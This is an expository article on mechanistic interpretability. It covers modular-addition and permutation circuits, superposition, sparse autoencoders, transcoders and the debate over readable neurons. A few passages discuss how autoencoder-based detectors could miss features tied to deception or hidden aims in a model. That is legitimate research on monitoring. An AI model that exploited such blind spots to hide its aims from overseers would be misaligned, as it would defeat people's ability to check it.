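The integral runs over all phases φ, and k is the quantity written as w above. A few dozen neurons together closely approximate the right-hand side, though no single neuron computes it. The explanation also held up in 150 more networks, and Yip and colleagues used it to bound the layer's error for all inputs without testing each one.

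### Two readings of the same networks

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group operation. Another is composing permutations, which means carrying out one rearrangement after another. Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 pairs to compose. Two teams studied networks of the same design on this task and disagreed about what the networks do.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the rotation account to a network that composes permutations. A rotation can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix of sines and cosines, and multiplying two such matrices adds their angles. Permutations can also be represented by matrices, and multiplying two of these gives the matrix for the combined permutation. The team concluded that the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two matrices with its neurons and gives the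 highest score to the permutation that matches the product. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When the team removed the larger family's product from the neurons, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, which only tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. In their account, neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets. One neuron might test whether the combined permutation sends 5 to 1, which happens exactly when the permutation applied first sends 5 to some position j and the other sends j to 1. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of j, then subtracts one permutation's number from the other's. If the result is zero, the combined permutation sends 5 to 1.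 Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of positions, identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of one permutation's contribution should stop the numbers from cancelling, and doing so reduced accuracy from almost 100% to 0%. Flipping both signs did no harm, as expected. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value even lowered the loss, which the matrix account does not predict. They argued that most of the earlier team's evidence fitted both accounts equally well.

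Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each team had noticed something true about individual neurons but neither had shown how the neurons work together. The networks do contain the matrices, which act by shuffling a small fixed set of vectors, and this shuffling produces the cosets. They also explained why networks in the first study strongly preferred one family of 4 × 4 matrices to another of the same size. A complete circuit needs only 25 neurons with the preferred family and 100 with the other.

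To check their account, they used compact proofs, a method introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program uses the explanation to build an idealized network and calculates how far the right answer's logit is above the others in that network. It then calculates the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the gap is larger than that difference, the real network must be right. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and if the explanation is good, the program finds it faster than it could by trying every input.

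A proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The proof guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these did not fit the explanation, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. Their proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, but they note that this is weak evidence against that explanation because the proof may have been too pessimistic.

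They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be right, and the results again seemed to support it. An explanation can therefore pass a series of sensible causal tests and still be wrong.

### Why a language model is harder

The modular addition work showed that at least some trained networks contain an algorithm that people can write down, check against the weights and use to explain a surprising event in training. The network learned the rotation method during training without anyone designing it in, and the researchers had to discover it.

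But the researchers had advantages that no one studying a language model has. They could run all 12,769 possible inputs, each with one right answer, and the network performed only this task. Mathematicians have long known that waves are the natural way to describe addition modulo a number, so the researchers had an obvious place to start. Stander and colleagues had similar advantages and still found the work hard and the result surprising. In a language model, many mechanisms share the same weights, and most of what the model does has no formula to check them against.

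The training was also unusual, because the network went through a small set of examples thousands of times while weight decay shrank weights that were no longer useful. Language models are trained on much of their text only once or a few times. When Nanda and colleagues gave small networks a steady supply of new examples on other tasks, the networks did not grok, although abilities still appeared suddenly. Larger models may therefore keep more partial and overlapping solutions than these small networks do.

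Compact proofs have a related problem, because a worst-case guarantee has to allow for every small deviation from the ideal network, and deviations with no pattern add up from one step to the next. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies this as a key obstacle even for a one-layer transformer without an MLP block.

Nanda and colleagues were unsure whether such complete analysis would ever scale to large models, or whether all of these models' sophisticated behaviour has an explanation people could understand. They thought it more plausible that researchers would recover fragments of large models and understand them by analogy with small ones.

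## Neurons, features and superposition

The most direct way to understand a network would be to explain it one neuron at a time. Neuroscientists had a similar idea, the neuron doctrine, which treats the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system. Sharkey and colleagues describe early studies of single artificial neurons as a homage to it. If each neuron in a classifier responded to one thing, researchers could label every neuron and then interpret the weights between them. A large positive weight from a "wheel" neuron to a "car" neuron would mean that wheels count as evidence for a car.

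Some neurons in InceptionV1 each respond to a single feature. Olah and colleagues found families of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle. When they gradually rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron's activation fell as that of the neuron for the next angle rose. But another neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these have something subtle in common, the researchers generated images that activate the neuron strongly. The images showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared pattern.

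Such neurons are even more common in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The weights between neurons like these are hard to reason about. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

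### Features and directions

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. They require that two distinct concepts each produce a large activation, and that changing this activation affect the model's behaviour related to both. Neuron 4e:55 responds to pictures of both cats and cars, but it would meet this standard only if changing its activation also affected how the network classifies both.

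A feature is harder to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If a feature is any function of the input, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If it is any property that people can understand, the definition leaves out whatever a protein model may have learned that chemists don't yet know. They prefer the third definition, a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it is also hard to apply, since nobody can train such a network to check.

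Barez and colleagues define a feature operationally, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept's presence and causally affects how the model expresses it. In most research this structure is a direction, a fixed weighted mixture of neurons. For example, a feature in a layer of three neurons might have the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the neurons' activations are 3, 4 and 1, the amount of the feature is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. A single neuron is a special case of a direction, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first neuron.

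The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts this way. In symbols, an activation vector h is approximately a sum of feature directions φ, each multiplied by its strength α on the current input:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

If the hypothesis is right, the dot product of φ and h roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of φ to h should push the model's behaviour towards that concept. The strong version covers every concept, while the weak version covers only some. Neither version implies that the network computes its features linearly. A network may need many layers to detect that a sentence is sarcastic, but it would then represent the result as an amount along one direction.

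There is good reason to expect this, because each neuron in the next layer begins with a weighted sum and so can in one step pick out a feature stored as a direction, whereas a more complicated code would take extra layers to read. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Barez and colleagues also count the success of linear probes, and of experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction, as support for the weak version.

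The strong version of the linear hypothesis looks wrong, or at least needs stretching. In the modular addition networks, each number's place on a circle takes two coordinates. One could reply that the sine and the cosine are the real features, each with its own direction. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. In a well-known example, researchers first found that a model trained on the board game Othello did not store black and white pieces as directions, but Neel Nanda then found clean directions for "my piece" and "my opponent's piece". The linear hypothesis survived because Nanda had a better idea of what the features were. This was a real discovery, but it also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, because a failure can always mean that nobody has thought of the right features yet.

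### More features than neurons

The ReLU encourages each neuron to represent one feature, but neurons often represent several. In 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested that this happens because the network has more features than neurons, so it spreads them over shared neurons to fit more in. They called this superposition. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to demonstrate it.

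Superposition is possible because a space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore hold far more features than neurons if the network can work despite some interference, meaning that one active feature makes others look slightly active.

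The toy network has to squeeze a list of n numbers into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover the list. Each number stands for one feature. It is zero with probability S, which is the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The researchers made up the data, so they knew the true features, which nobody does for a real model. The network computes:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

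Here x is the original list, h the compressed vector and x′ the attempt to recover x. Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same matrix turned on its side, takes the dot product of h with every direction. The loss adds up the squared errors, each weighted by the importance I of its feature:

loss = sum over features of I × (x − x′)²

Without the ReLU, the best strategy is always to store the m most important features at right angles and discard the rest. The interference from storing an extra feature would outweigh the benefit.

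With the ReLU, the best strategy depends on sparsity. Two features can share a single dimension if one pushes it up and the other pushes it down. When only the first is active, the dot products are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into 1 and 0, the correct values. When both are fully active, they cancel out and the network outputs 0 for both, so sharing a dimension helps only if this is rare.

Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

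### The pentagon worked through

Suppose five features have directions of length 1 at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, forming a regular pentagon, and each has a bias of −0.309. Because the directions have length 1, the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them. The table gives the dot products, and the outputs after adding the bias and applying the ReLU, for an input with only the 0° feature active and for one with both the 0° and 144° features active.

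| Feature | Only 0° active | After bias and ReLU | 0° and 144° active | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

The system works when only one feature is active. The ReLU removes the negative interference, and the bias is just large enough to cancel the 0.309 added to each neighbour's reading. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.691, and trained networks compensate by lengthening the feature directions. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, the reading returns to 1. The correction is imperfect because a feature at half strength reads 0.28 instead of 0.5.

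With features at 0° and 144° both active, the network gets everything wrong. The sum of the two directions points at 72°, so the network reports the one feature between them, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. (Neighbours do much better. If 0° and 72° are both active, the bias brings both readings to exactly 1 and the ReLU removes the rest.)

Sparsity determines how often such collisions occur. If each of the five features is active half the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on 81% of inputs. If each is active 10% of the time, this falls to 8%, and at 1% it falls to about 0.1%. A network that stores rare features in a pentagon therefore makes bad but rare mistakes, in exchange for representing three features that it would otherwise have to drop.

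Larger versions of the toy network behaved similarly. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network arranged the features in opposed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Each feature in a pair gets half a dimension, and each in a pentagon gets two fifths. The network also tended to jump from one arrangement to another as sparsity changed. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" of real models, and they found it very unclear what to generalize from it. They did show that the toy network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them, at least for a function as simple as the absolute value, so they suggested that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones.

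### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The toy network proves that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that it produces the ones in language models, because such neurons can also arise in other ways.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that responds to two contexts, even though a single on-off neuron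 has no room for the overlapping directions of superposition.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, from noise or from training rules that encourage sparse activations, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. In 2026, some researchers argued that the whole idea was a misreading.

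### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store features in superposition, the next problem is to find their directions without knowing in advance what the features are. The usual tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a model's activations. It has one unit for each direction in a large dictionary, often many times more than the activations have dimensions, and it tries to rebuild every activation vector from only a few of them:

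f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here h is the model's activation vector, f the list of feature strengths and ĥ the reconstruction. Column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of feature i. Training minimizes

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum over features of fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, the second penalizes the use of features, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The second term includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

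The pentagon shows why the penalty is needed. With only the 0° feature active, the autoencoder can rebuild h exactly from one unit of the 0° direction, for a penalty of λ. It can also rebuild h exactly from 1.62 units each of the 72° and 288° directions, for a penalty of 3.24λ. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so training favors the single-feature solution only because of the penalty.

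Penalizing the number of active features directly would give gradient descent no signal, because this number stays the same when a strength changes slightly. Penalizing strengths works, but it makes the autoencoder underestimate them. In the example, the loss for strength f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder outputs 0.9 for a feature whose true strength is 1. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several newer designs are meant to avoid it. Top-k autoencoders keep the k strongest features and set the others to zero, with no penalty on strength. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and leave any strength above it unchanged.

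No design can recover information that the model has lost. In the pentagon, the 0° and 144° features at full strength produce the same vector as the 72° feature at strength 0.618. An autoencoder would report the 72° feature, because that explains the vector with one feature instead of two, and anyone who saw only the vector would have no reason to disagree.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one point in a model. It doesn't explain how an MLP block turned its input into its output. A transcoder has almost the same equations, but it takes the block's input and predicts the block's output:

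f = ReLU(W_in h_in + b_in)

ĥ_out = W_out f + b_out

loss = ‖h_out − ĥ_out‖² + λ × (sum over features of fᵢ)

After training, a researcher can use the transcoder in place of the block and read its weights. Suppose an earlier part of the model adds a direction φ to the residual stream, and feature i of the transcoder has input weights wᵢ, a row of W_in. Each unit of φ then changes feature i's input by the dot product of wᵢ and φ, whatever else is in the prompt. (Cross-layer transcoders let one feature contribute to the outputs of several later blocks.) But the transcoder is trained only to match the block's output, so it may compute that output differently from the block.

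Overlapping directions can also make unrelated features look connected. In the pentagon, neighbouring features have a dot product of 0.309 although they have nothing to do with each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat this as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining a model in general. Bricken and colleagues had already found an example. Features for Arabic script in two separately trained models had almost the same activations, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their effects on the vocabulary was only 0.23. Their effects on Arabic tokens were similar, and most of the disagreement came from small effects on other tokens, which looked like noise.

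### What the autoencoders found

*Towards Monosemanticity* came out in October 2023, when the main question was whether sparse autoencoders worked at all. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already tried them on a transformer, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published similar findings at about the same time. Anthropic's team trained a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, then trained autoencoders of various sizes on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Of these features, 168 were dead (never active in 100 million examples), and the team set aside another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million.

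One author then scored features and neurons for how understandable they were, without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the examples that activate them most strongly, so the author looked at examples from the whole range of activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the author couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The team also gave Claude written explanations of features and neurons and asked it which tokens each one made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

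Some features had no counterpart among the neurons. One feature responded to DNA sequences, and turning it off made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. The neuron most similar to it hardly ever responded to DNA. Another feature responded to Hebrew, which did not appear among the examples that most strongly activated any neuron.

Such results could merely reflect patterns in the text, which would be there whatever the model had learned. To test this, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model's activations. Most of the features they could interpret now responded to single tokens, such as "file" or a full stop, and they could make little sense of the others. This is good evidence that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does, but weaker evidence that the autoencoder had found the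 units in which the model computes.

The researchers also compared two transformers that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its data. For each feature from one model, they found the most similar feature from the other. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

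In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested whether autoencoders would work on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

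Many of the features were abstract. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. A single feature might respond both to code with a security flaw and to a discussion of security flaws. Other features were connected with deception, flattery and the production of biological weapons. Changing a feature's strength could change what the model wrote, which suggests that the model uses at least some of these directions. Templeton and colleagues warned against overinterpreting the alarming features, since a model needs some representation of lying just to understand a novel in which someone lies. They chose their four main examples for being easy to interpret, so those examples are weak evidence about a typical feature.

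### What the dictionaries miss

The reconstructions leave a lot out. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP block's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as removing the block's contribution did. Bricken and colleagues describe this as recovering 79% of what the block contributes. An autoencoder with 131,072 features and a weaker penalty recovered 94.5%. The team expected each further gain to take more and more features, because the remainder probably consists of many rare ones.

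Adding features doesn't always help, either, since many of them die. In the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of features were dead after training in the version with 1 million, 35% in the version with 4 million, and 65% in the version with 34 million. The largest therefore had roughly 12 million working features. The team expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features.

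A larger dictionary also changes the features. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for text in base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384, a pattern they call feature splitting. It isn't obvious which of these dictionaries, if any, lists the features the model really has.

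Splitting can be informative. One of the three base64 features responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits, which made sense given how the model divides text into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so the token after a single digit probably doesn't start with another digit. The third feature was puzzling until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

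But the splitting may have no natural end. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some of what a model represents may be continuous, in which case no finite list of directions describes it correctly. The circles in the modular addition networks are a clear example of a continuous representation. An autoencoder with a few features would divide such a circle into a few arcs, and one with more features would divide it into shorter arcs, but neither would show that the arcs form a circle.

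Feature absorption is a more troublesome failure because it makes labels unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't activate on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" also encodes its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose representing "short" takes one unit each of two directions at right angles. Using a feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ, but a single feature pointing between them can produce the same vector at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Anyone who relies on the "starts with S" feature then gets a false negative. An alarm based on a "deception" feature could fail in the same way on the kinds of deception that were common enough to have their own features.

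Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a great deal. This casts doubt on the idea that an autoencoder uncovers a fixed list of features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72, which sounds better, but half of the features fell below that.

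There is a theoretical reason to expect such instability. Mathematicians have proved that methods of this kind recover the true dictionary if its directions are close enough to perpendicular to one another. In language models, related features seem to cluster, so the proof probably doesn't apply, and several dictionaries may fit the same activations about equally well.

### The practical test and the replies

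In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations did better than probes that could use only sparse autoencoder features, particularly on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The team said it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

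This was a fair test of one of the main uses people had proposed for autoencoders. It also suggests that the information lost in reconstruction matters, since a probe on the features, unlike one on the raw activations, can use only what the autoencoder kept.

The best reply is that the comparison favours probes, because they are given labelled examples of a known concept and autoencoders get no labels. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods when the concept is known, and autoencoders for finding out what a model represents. The base64 features are a small example of such a discovery, and a safety researcher looking for an aim that nobody suspected would need a similar one. This reply is a large concession, though, because if autoencoders are for discovery, the features they miss matter more than the average quality of those they find, and failing to find a feature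 for a hidden aim is poor evidence that the model has no such aim.

Defenders can also point out that the methods have improved since 2023. In the comparisons that Barez and colleagues review, JumpReLU autoencoders gave the most accurate reconstructions for a given number of active features, and top-k autoencoders were the easiest to train. But on SAEBench, a set of tests published in 2025, better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks, and the ranking of designs varied from test to test. Few of these comparisons account for variation between random seeds. If two copies of one design trained with different seeds differ more from each other than from a rival design, a small advantage for either design is not evidence that it is better. Google kept making autoencoders, and later in 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a set for its Gemma 3 models.

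Transcoders have done somewhat better. Barez and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which transcoders performed at least as well as autoencoders, and they recommend transcoders for MLP blocks.

Another response is to change the model instead of the autoencoder. In 2026 Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a language model together with its autoencoder while pushing the feature directions towards right angles with one another. Each activation vector then has only one description in terms of the features, which removes much of the doubt about whether a dictionary is the right one. But the features belong to the altered model, so anyone using them to explain the original still has to show that the two models work alike.

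Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat any set of autoencoder features as one valid approximate description, not as the true features. This is a much more modest claim than people hoped to make in 2023, and it weakens the case for abandoning neurons, which are at least the same each time someone examines a model. That case rests heavily on results like the median score of 0 in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Researchers have since compared neurons with transcoder features in much larger models.

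## Whether single neurons can be read after all

In 2023 two results persuaded many researchers to stop trying to read single neurons in language models. One was the median score of 0 out of 14 in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The other came from an OpenAI project on GPT-2, an older language model with about 307,000 neurons. The team gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron and had it write a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description alone to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages, and the team scored the description by how closely the predictions tracked the real activations. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), more than 1,000 descriptions reached a correlation of 0.8, or roughly one neuron in 300. By the team's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

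A low score can mean that a neuron has no short description, or only that GPT-4 failed to find it. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now puts much of the blame on poor tools and older models. This is a change of mind that goes against his own work, since he also co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

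Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and published the main technical paper supporting the essay. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported on talks between OpenAI and Goodfire. A second article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, added that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Because so much money is at stake, evidence from outside Goodfire matters more than usual, and there is a fair amount of it.

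The dispute is hard to follow because people confuse three claims: that only a few neurons matter on any given token, that a short description can capture what a neuron does, and, most ambitiously, that people understand the network as a whole. The first could be true even if nobody could describe what those neurons do, and someone could describe every neuron well without understanding the network.

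### Neurons with two poles

Most current language models use a gated MLP block, whose neurons are slightly more complicated than ReLU neurons. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g (the gate) and u, and combines them:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

If g is 3, the activation is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the gate is almost closed, and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of u. The MLP block then multiplies the activation by a vector specific to that neuron and adds the result to the residual stream. A strongly negative activation therefore pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a strongly positive one.

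Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often count them as separate units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives a good reason for this. A large positive activation needs both g and u to be high, so the positive pole responds to inputs along the sum of the neuron's two weight vectors. The negative pole needs a high g and a low u, so it responds to inputs along their difference. These two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the poles can easily respond to unrelated things. Researchers who treat the two poles as one unit will therefore find more polysemantic neurons.

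### How many neurons matter

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. The model has to follow "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In some of the sentences, another noun comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

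The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates and set the rest to their average activations. If the chosen neurons are the right ones, the model should still prefer the correct verb, and it should lose that preference when only the chosen neurons are set to their averages. About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly on sentences that weren't used to choose them.

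Neurons had looked far worse than the features of sparse autoencoders in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers had examined the output of the MLP block, where the contributions of all the neurons are mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from the scoring method. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation gradually from its value in one sentence to its value in another and averages the gradient along the way, which can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as linear for the sentence at hand. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, neurons did about as well as autoencoder features.

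Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, though. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for general text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 most active and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would be an increase of 0.058, which would typically lower the probability of the right token by about 6%.

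This result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test counted how many neurons each model had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no router and use every neuron on every token.

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
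|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose about twentyfold, to 286,000. Describing each of these in ten words would take nearly three million words, too many for a useful explanation of a single token.

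The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept also looks less impressive because they left alone their model's shared expert, which runs on every token. With its neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although inneratom-ai found that ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss. A mixture of experts may also make its neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert handles only the tokens that the router sends it. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. This may not hold for the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has not yet checked.

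In one experiment 200 neurons are enough, while another takes 286,000, partly because the models differ and partly because the researchers wanted to explain different things. Arora and colleagues asked which neurons switch the model's prediction from "is" to "are". They didn't need to explain what the two sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and the neurons' average values could supply it. The loss test penalizes every mistake on any kind of text, and it sets neurons to zero instead of to their averages. It also ranks neurons by how active they are, which doesn't necessarily reflect how much they matter.

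So the first claim holds for narrow questions, but it holds for whole predictions only if "few" means a modest percentage. Because the count rises with model size, explaining everything behind a prediction requires reading more neurons in a larger model, however clear each one is. The rise doesn't show that neurons become less clear as models grow, since a larger model may use more information on each token.

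### The cat-and-car neuron again

A separate question is whether a short description can capture a neuron's role. Cammarata's evidence on this begins with InceptionV1, where he now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade press account of the essay, lists other things that activate the neuron, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels reduce its activation.

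The images that Cammarata and his colleagues generated in 2020 showed whiskers and fur instead. But InceptionV1's training data contains many cats and dogs, so animal details could appear in the images even if the neuron was responding to something else. The new method generates images that activate the network more like real photographs do, and it also examines what suppresses the neuron.

*Zoom In* had also illustrated superposition with a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over neurons for dogs. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so no car signal was hidden in it. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons actually detect objects that face the camera squarely, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking up at its owner.

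He then retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements from later networks, without changing its size or training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but by his assessment 99% to 100% are in the new version. He also cut one layer of the original from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. Those ten neurons covered broader categories, rather than the unrelated things they should have represented if a shortage of neurons leads to superposition. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

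This is good evidence that bad design and bad tools made InceptionV1's neurons look harder to interpret than they were, but weaker evidence about superposition in general. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues built, features shared dimensions only if they were rare, and curves are common in photographs. One would expect superposition to be more useful in language models, because most of what they learn comes up rarely.

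Neurons are also not the best units in every image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. Cammarata could accept this result, because AlexNet is older than the improvements he credits, but he would then have to concede that only some networks are "already clean".

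### One main job

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, though many also have minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says he included the numbers partly because early readers wanted a figure.

The figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one subject. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, which most people would probably accept as the same subject. Another neuron responds to the *Titanic* and also seemed to respond to unrelated text. In many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

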